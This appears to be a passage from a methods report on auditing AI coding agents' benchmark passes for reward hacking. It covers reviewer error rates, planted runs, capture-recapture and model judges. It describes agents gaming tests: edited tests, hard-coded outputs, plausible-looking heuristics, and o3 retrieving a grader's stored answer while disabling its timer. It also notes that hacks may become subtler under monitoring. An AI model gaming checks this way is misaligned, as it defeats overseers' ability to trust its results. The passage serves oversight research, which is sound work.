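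A program can shorten the material by running the search for suspicious commands described earlier and putting the matches in a short extract with the diff. Each match should link to its place in the full trajectory so the reviewer can check what came before and after. This removes thousands of lines of routine output, but a hack that uses none of those commands will be missing from the extract. The auditor can check for such hacks by having reviewers read the full trajectory for a random tenth of the runs.

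It makes sense for the diff to start with the riskiest files, such as tests and anything the grader loads. Showing reviewers which parts they haven't opened may not be enough to make them more thorough. Becker and colleagues cite two eye-tracking studies in which people searched no more thoroughly when they could see which parts of a display they had not yet looked at.

### Second readers and the time budget

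At 25 minutes each, 150 runs take 62.5 hours to read once. A reviewer who reads ten runs a day needs 15 working days. Reading every run twice takes 125 hours, though two reviewers working in parallel can still finish in 15 days.

Suppose the reviewers make mistakes independently, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, as in the first section's example. They will disagree on about 18 of the 150 runs, and a third person will need another 7.5 hours to settle them. The alternative is to spend the extra time reviewing more runs.

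| Plan | Hours | Expected estimate if the true rate is 10% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 runs, read once | 62.5 | 12.5% | 2.7 points |
| 300 runs, read once | 125 | 12.5% | 1.9 points |
| 150 runs, read twice and settled | 132.5 | 9.8% | 2.4 points |

Reading 300 runs once gives a more precise but biased estimate. The second reading brings the estimate close to the true value because most mistakes lead to a disagreement, which the third person is assumed to settle correctly. The gain is smaller if both reviewers overlook the same hacks. In the worst case, the second reviewer finds none of the hacks that the first missed, and the estimate would be about 8.2%.

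Evidence from visual search is mixed on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it did and another in which it didn't. Those experiments used brief searches, whereas a second reader of code has more chances to notice something the first reader didn't.

The second reviewer should read the queue in reverse order. If each reviewer's sensitivity falls from 90% at the start to 70% at the end, two reviewers using the same order together catch 99% of the illegitimate passes at the start of the queue but only 91% at the end. With reversed orders, they catch 96% to 97% throughout, again assuming their mistakes are independent.

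### Enriched queues

If reviewers miss hacks because they rarely see any, the auditor can put more hacked runs in the queue. The stratified audit described earlier already does this. Nearly a third of its sample was illegitimate, and the weights correct the estimate for this enrichment. Enrichment only helps if the auditor mixes the flagged and unflagged runs and hides the flags. Otherwise, reviewers will soon learn that unflagged runs are nearly always legitimate.

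Becker and colleagues tested enrichment by adding 50 displays that all had a target to 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which had one. Participants found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, and their false alarms stayed below 2.2%. When they searched for two different letters, however, detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. Adding runs with hard-coded values would therefore do little to help reviewers notice copied solutions, so the added runs should cover many kinds of hack. These can be planted runs with known labels, which also make it possible to measure sensitivity.

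An enriched queue may also produce more false flags. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to improve detection, of which only bursts of frequent targets worked, and these also raised false alarms. Suppose enrichment raises sensitivity from 80% to 88% but lowers specificity from 95% to 92% in the first section's example of 600 passes. Missed hacks fall from 12 to about 7, while false flags rise from 27 to about 43. Reading every flagged run a second time would remove most of the false flags with little extra work.

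### Model-written summaries

A language model can condense a trajectory into a page, and several research teams already use models to prepare runs for human readers. For *LongRCA Bench*, a model wrote factual summaries to help annotators navigate the runs, without suggesting what had gone wrong. For *SearchAuditor*, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed likely errors and gave reasons, and one annotator checked each proposal. *Failure as a Process* (2026) went further by having the same model draft the labels, which two people then checked against the full trajectory.

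The risk that readers defer to a model grows as it supplies more of the judgement. In *Failure as a Process*, kappa between the two annotators ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, but both had started from the same draft, so a mistake they both accepted would count as agreement. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of false statements by agents in industrial workflows, avoided this deference by hiding the model judge's output from the human reviewer. The reviewer rejected about one in five of the judge's flags, but might have accepted some of them after reading the judge's reasoning.

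A summary of a run can help each reviewer catch more hacks but reduce the share that two reviewers catch between them. Suppose summaries mention the hack in 80% of illegitimate runs. Each reviewer catches 90% of the hacks that the summary mentions and 30% of those it omits, compared with 75% of all hacks when there is no summary. Apart from the effect of the summary, the reviewers' mistakes are independent. One reviewer then catches 78% of hacks with summaries and 75% without them, but two reviewers catch about 89% with summaries and 94% without them, because both tend to miss the hacks that the summary omits.

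| Readers | Illegitimate passes caught |
|---|---|
| One, without a summary | 75.0% |
| One, with a summary | 78.0% |
| Two, both with the same summary | 89.4% |
| Two, both without a summary | 93.8% |
| Two, only one with a summary | 94.5% |

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. When a summary omits a hack, everyone who relies on the summary is likely to miss that hack. Only one of the two readers should therefore get the summary. It should list actions with their step numbers, such as "opened the test file at step 41", and leave out any verdict. The reader who gets it should open the cited steps, because the model that wrote the summary may have repeated the agent's claim that it fixed the bug.

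## Blatant and subtle hacks: what reviewers catch and how to estimate the rest

A reviewer reading a diff will probably notice an edited test, but even a rested reviewer with plenty of time may overlook a shortcut that looks like ordinary code. To correct the false-pass rate for missed hacks, an auditor has to find out how often reviewers miss each kind of hack.

### From edited tests to plausible shortcuts

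A hack is blatant if a reviewer can see it at a glance, and subtle if recognising it takes knowledge of the task or further testing. The price table in the postage task is blatant. This version is subtle:

```diff
- return 4 + 2 * (floor(weight) - 1)
+ # allow for small errors in the scale
+ return 4 + 2 * (ceil(weight - 0.15) - 1)
```

The code prices the three test parcels correctly but charges 8 euros instead of 10 for a parcel of 3.05 kg. The reason in the comment for subtracting 0.15 is believable. A reviewer has to notice that the task description doesn't mention scales, or that the smallest fraction of a kilogram in the test weights is 0.2 kg, to recognize the hack.

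| Hack | Example in the postage task | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Edited test | Changing the expected price at 2.5 kg to 6 euros | The list of changed files |
| Hard-coded outputs | A table of the three expected prices | The diff |
| Special case in plausible code | Rounding up only if the weight ends in .5 or .2 | The diff and the test inputs |
| Heuristic that fits the tests | Subtracting 0.15 kg before rounding up | Knowledge of the task, or a new test |

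METR found that a hack can be easy to recognise by hand when the model explains its strategy, but that recognising one can otherwise take familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code. In one of its examples, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the grader compared the output with a correct answer the grader had already calculated. o3's function searched the running program for that answer and returned it. o3 also turned off a step that the grader needed to measure the real running time. The function still contained a genuine calculation to use if it found no stored answer.

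A comment in the code explained the whole scheme, so this hack was easy to spot. Without the comment, a reviewer would have needed to know where the grader kept its answer and how it timed the program.

METR warns that hacks may become subtler if developers penalise a model each time a monitor catches it hacking. Suppose 200 passes contain 10 blatant and 10 subtle hacks, and reviewers catch 95% of the blatant ones and 40% of the subtle ones. On average, they find 13.5 hacks and report a rate of 6.8%. If a retrained model produces 2 blatant and 18 subtle hacks in 200 passes, the same reviewers find 9.1 on average and report 4.6%. The reported rate falls by about a third even though the true rate is still 10%.

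Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that reviewers more often missed hacks that were less direct, although the reviewers were language models rather than humans.

### Heuristics that pass hidden tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) puts 154 difficult programming-contest problems into an environment where hacking is easy, because the agent can read and edit most of the tests and the script that runs them. The researchers hold back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and run them after the agent finishes. They also check for edits to the test files and ask model judges to read the solution.

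Gabor and colleagues distinguish hacks, such as hard-coded outputs, from heuristic solutions, which have some structure but don't solve the problem in general. For example, a heuristic solution might try every possibility for small inputs and return 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right. The researchers don't count such solutions as hacks, since they could be an agent's best effort. Under an audit rule that requires a general solution, they are illegitimate passes even if they are the agent's best effort.

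The results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Sonnet 4, show how well hidden tests catch each kind. These counts come from the published percentages for the 145 problems with unambiguous tests:

| Solution that passed the visible tests | Runs | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 63 | 2 |
| Hard-coded outputs | 1 | 1 |
| Heuristic solution | 6 | 3 |

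The hidden tests caught the hard-coded solution but only three of the six heuristic ones. The other three passed every test because the contest's test inputs were poorly distributed. The two legitimate attempts that failed used correct but slow algorithms.

A legitimate run can also look like a hack at first glance. One program calculated its result, then compared it with a list of specific numbers only to decide how many decimals to print, because the tests set that number arbitrarily. The comparison looks like hard-coding, and a judge based on GPT-5 flagged the run, but Gabor and colleagues cleared it.

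The human review covered 27 problems, all flagged by a model judge or an automatic check. The researchers also looked at some unflagged solutions but don't say how many. As far as they know, GPT-5 missed no hacks on the unambiguous problems. But their count would not include a hack that every method missed, so GPT-5's true sensitivity could be lower.

### Hacks with known labels

An auditor can avoid this problem by starting with runs whose labels are already known. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, January 2026) provides such a set, called TRACE, with 517 coding runs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the runs, with instructions to let each hack emerge gradually and make it hard to detect. The final set has 268 runs with a hack and 249 without.

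Three software engineers independently judged whether each run was realistic and contained a hack, and how hard the hack was to detect. Their agreement on whether a run contained a hack was high, with a kappa of 0.78. They rated difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long detection took, and the average was 2.5. The engineers accepted about 81% of the runs, and Deshpande and colleagues removed the rest. The engineers had reason to reject any run in which they couldn't find the hack, so TRACE probably contains few hacks that a careful engineer would miss.

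The best model, GPT-5.2, had a published detection rate of 45% when it judged runs one at a time and 63% when it compared several runs in a group. Each rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacks and one for clean runs. The F1 score for hacks combines the share of hacks the model flags (its sensitivity) with the share of its flags that are correct. An auditor therefore can't use either rate as the sensitivity in a correction formula. On TRACE's mix of runs, a model that flagged everything would have a sensitivity of 100% but score only 34%, while a model that caught 12% of the hacks and never flagged a clean run would score 45%, the same as GPT-5.2 judging runs one at a time.

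Models scored between 0.6 and 0.95 at naming the type of hack when it involved edited tests or targeted test cases, but only between 0 and 0.4 for hacks that depend on the purpose of the task, such as using leaked information. They also tended to clear a run if the user had accepted the result or the agent had admitted the shortcut. A written rule that neither of these makes a pass legitimate would help human reviewers avoid the same mistake.

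Human reviewers might also benefit from comparing runs, though Deshpande and colleagues tested this only on models. If four other passing diffs for the postage task round up without subtracting anything, the fifth looks odd because it subtracts 0.15 first. Reading four short diffs takes a few minutes, and they don't affect the sampling because the reviewer doesn't label them. The comparison would mislead the reviewer if most of the runs used the same loophole, since the hack would then look normal. The models also did better when a larger share of the runs they compared was clean.

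### Lessons from program repair

Researchers faced the same problem years before language models could fix bugs. Early repair programs tried many small changes to the code and kept any patch that passed the tests. The developers of GenProg, the best known of these programs, reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

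For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some tests had checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. GenProg had correct patches for only 2 of the other 18 bugs. Counted by bug, 53 of the 55 reported successes (96%) were false.

Of the 110 patches that gave the right output on the tests, 104 only deleted part of the program's functionality. Yet other researchers had earlier asked developers maintenance questions about GenProg's patches, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that any of those developers thought the patches were wrong. Nobody had asked them to judge correctness, and even a blatant fault can escape people who are reading code for another purpose.

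In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) gave 189 patches from eight repair tools to 35 professional developers, with five developers judging each patch. The developers saw each patch next to the original human fix and decided whether the two were equivalent. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4%). A majority labelled 152 patches incorrect and 35 correct, and the other 2 had no majority.

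The researchers who built the repair tools had already labelled the same patches. If the developers' majority is right, those earlier labels can be scored like a reviewer's:

| Earlier label | Majority: incorrect | Majority: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 133 | 2 |
| Correct | 10 | 33 |
| Unknown | 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | **152** | **35** |

This gives a sensitivity of 133/152 = 88% and a specificity of 33/35 = 94%. Auditing passing runs is harder, because most of the patches in the study were wrong, whereas reviewers of passing runs usually see few illegitimate ones.

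Some of the developers' own mistakes were easy to correct. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority and invited them to look again, without telling them they were in the minority. Of the 8 who replied, 5 changed their label to the majority's.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used tests to find faults in newer agents' patches that reviewers might overlook. The 877 patches, from three coding agents, had all passed SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the bug. When they also ran each project's other tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

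They then used differential testing, which looks for inputs that make two versions of a program behave differently. A language model wrote tests meant to pass with the agent's patch and fail with the human fix, or the reverse. These tests showed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

One of these patches has a subtle fault. In SymPy, a mathematics library, creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off caused a false error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, while the human fix repaired the check. Both versions passed the benchmark's tests, but only the human fix still rejected points with imaginary coordinates when evaluation was off. To see this from the code, Wang and colleagues had to look up how two other functions worked.

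A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, because a task may have several acceptable solutions. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. If only the 22 are wrong, differential testing implies that 0.296 × 22/77 = 8.5% of all passing patches are incorrect. If the uncertain ones are also wrong, the figure is 28%. The paper's own estimate is 11.0%, which counts only the certain cases but includes patches that failed the projects' other tests.

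These were mostly honest mistakes, so they are better evidence about illegitimate passes in general than about hacks. But differential testing is also useful in a hack audit because it can expose a bad patch before any reviewer notices it.

### Estimating misses with planted runs

To measure sensitivity, an auditor can mix planted runs with known labels into the queue and count how many of the planted hacks reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers read 200 passing runs and find 10 blatant hacks and 4 subtle ones, a rate of 14/200 = 7%. They also catch 95% of the planted blatant hacks and 40% of the planted subtle ones. Dividing each count by its sensitivity gives an estimate of how many hacks the 200 runs really contain:

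Blatant: 10 / 0.95 = 10.5

Subtle: 4 / 0.40 = 10.0

Corrected rate: 20.5 / 200 = 10.3%

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the two sensitivity estimates. If the 40% sensitivity for subtle hacks comes from reviewers catching 8 of 20 planted runs, its Wilson interval is 22% to 61%. The number of subtle hacks could then range from 4/0.61 = 6.5 to 4/0.22 = 18, and the corrected rate could range from about 8.5% to 14%.

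That range leaves out the chance variation in the 10 and the 4. Adding it, with the method of squared distances from the stratified audit, gives roughly 6% to 20%. Most of this width comes from the small counts, since the range would still be about 6% to 19% if the auditor knew that the sensitivity was exactly 40%. So in this example, reading more real runs would help more than planting more hacks. Measuring the sensitivity to within 10 points would take about 92 planted subtle hacks, or 38 hours of reading at 25 minutes each.

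The auditor should estimate blatant and subtle hacks separately. If 15 of the 20 planted runs were blatant and 5 subtle, reviewers would catch about 81% of them overall. Dividing the 14 hacks they found by 0.81 gives a rate of 8.6%, which is too low because blatant hacks make up a larger share of the planted hacks than of the real ones.

Dividing by sensitivity also fails when reviewers find nothing, since zero divided by 0.40 is still zero. The solution is to divide an upper bound instead. If reviewers find no subtle hacks in 200 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the rate of subtle hacks that they would catch. Dividing that by 0.40 gives an upper bound of about 3.8% on the rate of all subtle hacks.

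The hardest part is obtaining realistic planted runs. Confirmed hacks from earlier audits are genuine, but reviewers have already caught them, so they are easier to find than the average hack. Using them makes the measured sensitivity too high and the corrected rate too low. Passes exposed by hidden tests or differential testing are a better source, because finding them didn't depend on a reviewer noticing the hack.

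An auditor can also turn a legitimate run into a planted hack, for example by replacing the correct rounding in a postage run with the 0.15 version. The commands and test outputs in the trajectory have to match the new code, and the grader has to accept that code. Someone who isn't one of the reviewers should check the edited run for signs of editing, because TRACE's engineers rejected about a fifth of the runs that a model had written.

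Reviewers may know that the queue contains planted runs as long as they can't tell which runs are planted. The auditor removes the planted runs before calculating the false-pass rate.

### Correcting for false flags

Dividing by sensitivity assumes that every flag is correct. If reviewers also flag legitimate runs, the observed rate has two parts:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

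Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The reviewer in the first section's example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and reported a rate of 12.5%. The Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the true rate:

(0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%

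Small errors in specificity have a large effect on the estimated hack rate when hacks are rare. In the audit of 200 runs, reviewers caught an estimated 14 of 20.5 hacks, a combined sensitivity of 68%. If their specificity was 98% instead of 100%, nearly 4 of the 14 flags would be mistakes, and the corrected rate would be 0.05/0.66 = 7.6% instead of 10.3%.

The formula can give a negative rate. If the reviewer with 95% specificity had flagged only 3% of runs, the result would be −2.7%, because that reviewer would flag 5% of runs on average even if all were legitimate. The auditor should then report an estimate of zero with an upper limit.

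### Known-good controls

The auditor measures specificity by planting runs known to be legitimate. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows why such controls matter. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, and 47 of the original human fixes. All the agents' patches in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's grader. METR didn't tell the maintainers where any particular patch came from.

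The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them. They were deciding whether to merge each patch and could reject it for poor style, so reviewers who look only for hacks should have a much higher specificity. But without the human fixes as controls, METR would have blamed the agents for rejections that reflect how strict or inconsistent maintainers are.

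METR corrects for this by dividing by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, the adjusted figure is 0.34/0.68 = 50%. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula with a sensitivity of 100%, meaning that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they accept 10% of such patches, the share of good patches is lower:

(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 41%

METR has a little evidence that maintainers rarely accept bad patches. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the grader, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But a patch that fails the tests is probably easier to reject than a bad patch that passes them.

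After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate, and METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the passing patches. METR calculated its error bars as if the 68% were exact. That figure comes from only 47 controls, so its Wilson interval is 54% to 80%, and the 50% in the example could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes from their own projects. If so, the 68% is too high and the adjustment is too small.

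A hack audit would need many known-good runs as controls to measure specificity well. Suppose reviewers flag 1 of 50 controls. The estimated false-flag rate is 2%, but the interval runs from about 0.3% to 10.5%. At the upper end, all 14 flags in the audit of 200 runs could be mistakes. Reading 50 controls takes about 21 hours, while a second person can check the 14 flagged runs in 6. If the second person removes nearly all false flags, the auditor can go back to dividing the flag rate by sensitivity.

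### Overlap between two methods

An auditor with no planted runs can estimate the missed hacks from the overlap between two detection methods. Ecologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. For hacks, the formula is

estimated total = (found by first method × found by second method) / found by both

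METR's two screens, described earlier, are a small example. The score screen found 3 hacks and the model judge found 4, with 2 in common. The judge caught 2 of the 3 hacks the score screen found, which suggests it catches about two-thirds of all hacks. If its 4 hacks are two-thirds of the total, the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the 5 the screens found together. The numbers are too small to rely on. With 1 hack in common instead of 2, the estimate would be 12.

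The estimate is also probably too low, because the formula assumes that hacks missed by one method are no harder for the other to find. A hack that produces an ordinary score and leaves no suspicious trace in the trajectory would escape both of METR's screens. Such hacks don't appear in any of the three counts, so the formula can't allow for them.

Suppose there are 10 blatant and 10 subtle hacks, and each of two methods finds 9 of the blatant ones and 2 of the subtle ones. If the methods miss hacks independently within each kind, on average they both find 8.1 of the same blatant hacks and 0.4 of the same subtle ones. The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14, when the true number is 20. The methods have found 13 or 14 hacks between them, so the estimate wrongly suggests that they have missed almost none.

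Applying the formula to each kind separately would give the correct answer here, 10 blatant and 10 subtle hacks. In a real audit of this size, though, the reviewers would usually have only 0 or 1 subtle hacks in common, so the estimate would be useless.

Figures from Le and colleagues let us check the estimate against a larger count. They used two test-generating programs to find incorrect patches. One caught 27 and the other 31, for a total of 51 different patches, so both caught 7. That gives an estimated total of 27 × 31 / 7 = 120, while developers had labelled 152 patches incorrect by majority vote. The estimate is too low, but much closer than the 51 the programs found. Shared blind spots may not explain the gap, because two programs working independently would both catch about 5.5 of the 152 on average, and chance could easily raise that to 7.

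Two methods that specialise in different hacks cause the opposite error. If one screen finds only edited tests and the other finds only hard-coded outputs, they share few or no hacks, so the estimate is far too high or requires dividing by zero.

The same formula can be applied to two human reviewers. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the reviewers each flagged 10 runs, 7 of them the same. If all the flags are correct, the formula gives 10 × 10 / 7 = 14.3 illegitimate passes, barely more than the 13 they flagged. Two people with similar training are likely to overlook the same subtle hacks, so the estimate is weak evidence that they missed only one.

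A reviewer and a set of generated tests make a better pair because they tend to fail for different reasons. Le and colleagues found that developers took about as long to judge patches that generated tests had caught as other patches, which suggests that whether the tests catch a patch has little to do with how hard people find it to judge. However, the pair can only be used to estimate how many passes contain faulty code, not how many contain a copied fix.

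## Extending a small human audit with a model judge

In most of the larger audits of 2025 and 2026, a model judge reads every run and people check a few, mainly to save time. At 25 minutes a run, one person would need about 1,590 hours to read the 3,810 passing runs in Luo and colleagues' study. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) logged far longer runs. Its agents worked on 20 large software projects, such as writing a C compiler, and its 1,300 runs averaged 27.2 million tokens each. Most of those tokens are earlier text that the software resends to the model at every step. Only about 0.5% are new text from the model, but reading just that part would take about 7.5 hours per run, or nearly 10,000 hours in total.

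A model judge makes mistakes, so the share of runs it flags isn't the false-pass rate. A small human audit can measure those mistakes and correct for them, provided people also read some of the runs the judge cleared.

### Scale AI's sequence of judges

Luo and colleagues put each of the 3,810 passing runs through four steps:

1. **Pre-scan.** A program searches the trajectory for signs of an exploit, such as commands that read the repository's history, contacts with outside servers, or access to files that the grader depends on. If the agent read the history, the program also compares what it saw with what it submitted.
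2. **Primary judge.** A language model reads the trajectory, the scan results, the grader's output and the submission. It labels the pass legitimate, unearned or an unearned violation. It reads every run, including those with no flags.
3. **Opposing judge.** If the first label is legitimate, a second judge tries to establish a violation, without seeing that label. If the first label is unearned, the second judge sees the label and the reasoning, and tests whether the evidence holds up.
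4. **Arbitration.** If the two judges disagree, a different model decides.

Disagreement between the judges changed the label in 7.9% of cases, or about 300 runs if that share is of all 3,810. When the primary judge clears a pass, the second judge is told to look for a violation, so it may overlook an honest mistake that the tests didn't catch. The pipeline is therefore probably better at finding hacks than other illegitimate passes.

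### What 31 matching labels establish

To validate the pipeline, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs. They agreed on the three-way label for 31, and the pipeline matched their label on each of those. According to the table reconstructed earlier, only 1 of the 31 was a legitimate pass, and the other 30 were unearned.

| | Matches | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30 of 30 unearned passes | 100% | 89% to 100% |
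| Specificity | 1 of 1 legitimate pass | 100% | 21% to 100% |

The match is fairly good evidence that the pipeline recognises clear cases of unearned passes, but it gives almost no information about how often the pipeline flags legitimate passes. Both rows also exclude the 8 runs the researchers disagreed on, which were probably the hardest.

The sensitivity figure also depends on how the researchers chose the 39 runs, which they describe only as "sampled". Over all 29 combinations of model and benchmark, the pipeline found violations or other unearned passes in 313 of 3,391 passed tasks, or 9.2%. At that rate, a random sample of 39 would contain about 4 unearned passes, but the two researchers agreed on 33. Strict labelling can't explain the gap, because the pipeline matched them wherever they agreed, so the sample must have favoured suspicious runs. If the researchers drew it mainly from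 runs that the pipeline had already flagged, a sensitivity near 100% was guaranteed, because the sample would contain few, if any, hacks that the pipeline had missed.

The estimate depends heavily on the pipeline's specificity, and one correctly cleared run can't rule out a specificity of 95%. At that level, if the pipeline catches every unearned pass and each passed task is treated as one run, about 162 of the 313 flags would be wrong, and the true rate would be 4.5% instead of 9.2%.

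### Audits that check only flagged runs

In SWE-Marathon, a model judge gave every run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 means the agent took some step towards an exploit, and a score of at least 0.85 means the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass of the grader. Desai and colleagues report that 13.8% of runs reached the first threshold and 10.2% reached the second, or 132 runs, none of which passed.

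This suggests a false-pass rate of zero, at least for hacks. But a hack that fooled both the grader and the judge would count as an honest pass. The judge also saw the grader's output, which probably made it easier to spot hacks that the grader had already caught. Desai and colleagues don't report comparing the scores with human labels, and they acknowledge that they haven't measured how many exploits the judge misses. It would help to have people read 60 randomly chosen passes. If they found no hacks, the rule of three would put the rate below 5%.

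GSO is a benchmark in which agents make existing code run faster. Its developers checked their hack detector by hand much more often, reviewing hundreds of its detections to refine it. The detector gives GPT-5 the tests, an expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short set of criteria. GPT-5 judges each patch several times, and the majority verdict becomes the label. The detector flagged about 30% of all attempts on average, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests.

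Repeated votes reduce random errors but not consistent ones. If each vote is right 70% of the time and the votes are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. But if GPT-5 never recognises a certain kind of hack, all five votes on that hack will be wrong. The detector also isn't given the agent's trajectory, so it is unlikely to detect a copied solution.

| Audit | What the judge read | Human check | Did people read unflagged runs? |
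|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 3,810 passing runs | 39 runs, labelled by two people | At least 1 |
| Desai and colleagues | 1,300 runs, passed or failed | None reported | None reported |
| GSO | Attempts by recent models | Hundreds of flagged patches | None reported |

Checking only flagged runs can make an estimate worse. Suppose a judge flags 360 of 3,000 passing runs (12%), and 330 of those are illegitimate. The judge also clears 120 illegitimate passes, so the true rate is 450/3,000 = 15%. People who read all 360 flagged runs would remove the 30 wrong flags and report 11%, which is further from the true rate than the judge's 12%.

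### The prediction-powered estimate

The remedy is to read a random sample of all 3,000 runs, whatever the judge said about them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine such a sample with the judge's labels. If an illegitimate pass counts as 1 and a legitimate one as 0, then

estimate = judge's rate on all runs + average of (human label − judge label) on the audited runs

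Suppose reviewers label 200 random runs from the 3,000, with these results:

| | Human: illegitimate | Human: legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: illegitimate** | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| **Judge: legitimate** | 8 | 168 | 176 |
| **Total** | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The difference is +1 for each of the 8 runs the judge missed, −1 for each of the 2 it wrongly flagged, and 0 for the rest:

estimate = 12% + (8 − 2)/200 = 12% + 3% = 15%

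The margin of error includes uncertainty in both the differences and the judge's rate. The variance of the differences is the share of runs with a disagreement minus the square of the average difference, or 10/200 − 0.03² = 0.0491. The variance of the judge's labels is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056.

margin = 1.96 × √(0.0491/200 + 0.1056/3,000) = 3.3 points

The human labels alone also give 30/200 = 15%, but with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/200) = 4.9 points. To reach 3.3 points without the judge, reviewers would have to read about 450 runs instead of 200, which would take another 106 hours.

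The gain comes from correcting for an unlucky sample. Suppose the 200 runs had included only 18 flagged ones, with 16 correct flags, 2 wrong ones and 8 misses. The human labels alone would give 24/200 = 12%. But the judge flagged only 9% of the sample, compared with 12% of the full list, so the sample contains too few suspicious runs. The prediction-powered estimate corrects for this by adding the judge's net undercount in the sample, (8 − 2)/200 = 3%, to its 12% flag rate on the full list, which still gives 15%.

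Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator". The judge doesn't have to be accurate, because the audited runs are used to measure its errors, but those runs must be a random sample. If the auditor reads a larger share of the flagged runs, the weights from the stratified estimate apply instead.

The 3.3-point margin applies to the rate for passes of this kind in general. For the rate among these 3,000 passes only, the second part of the margin disappears because the judge has read all of them. With the finite population correction, the margin is then 3.0 points. Both margins assume independent runs, so an audit with several runs per task needs a design effect here too.

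Like the Wald interval, the formula is also unreliable when counts are small. If the judge and the reviewers agreed on all 200 runs, the first part of the margin would be zero and the total margin would be only 1.2 points. But by the rule of three, the judge could still be missing illegitimate passes in up to 1.5% of all runs.

### When a weak judge gives no gain

Adding the judge gives a narrower interval than the human labels alone only if the judge's disagreements with the reviewers vary less than the human labels do. In this example, the interval becomes wider once there are more than about 24 disagreements in 200 runs.

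*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ (lambda), that depends on how well the judge's labels track the human ones:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all runs − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate, and setting λ = 0 removes the judge's influence. The next table compares the margins for four judges. In each case, reviewers find 30 illegitimate passes among the 200 runs. The first three judges flag 12% of runs, and the last flags none.

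| Missed | Wrongly flagged | Labels correct | Margin, λ = 1 | Margin, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 95% | 3.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 15 | 9 | 88% | 4.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 14 | 83% | 5.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 30 | 0 | 85% | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. A judge that clears every run is right 85% of the time but adds no information. The judge in the third row is 83% accurate and adds a little, narrowing the margin from 4.9 to 4.8 points with the best λ of about 0.28. That is hardly worth the cost of running it.

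### Correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity

Auditors can instead apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the judge, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The judge in the main example has a sensitivity of 22/30 = 73% and a specificity of 168/170 = 98.8%. The formula gives the same estimate:

(0.12 + 0.988 − 1) / (0.733 + 0.988 − 1) = 15%

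The margin is wider, at about 4.1 points, because the sensitivity comes from only 30 runs. But the Rogan-Gladen formula works even if the labelled runs have a different false-pass rate from the runs under audit. Suppose the auditor measures the judge on an older benchmark where 40% of passes are illegitimate and finds the same sensitivity and specificity. The average difference between human and judge labels there is about 10 points, so the prediction-powered estimate would be 12% + 10% = 22%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 15%.

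An auditor can therefore test the judge on planted runs and choose how many illegitimate and legitimate ones to include. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about 10 of each, then using the results to set the split. In this example, 84 illegitimate and 116 legitimate runs would reduce the margin from 4.1 to about 3.4 points. As with human reviewers, the planted hacks have to be as hard to spot as the real ones.

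### A judge validated on another model

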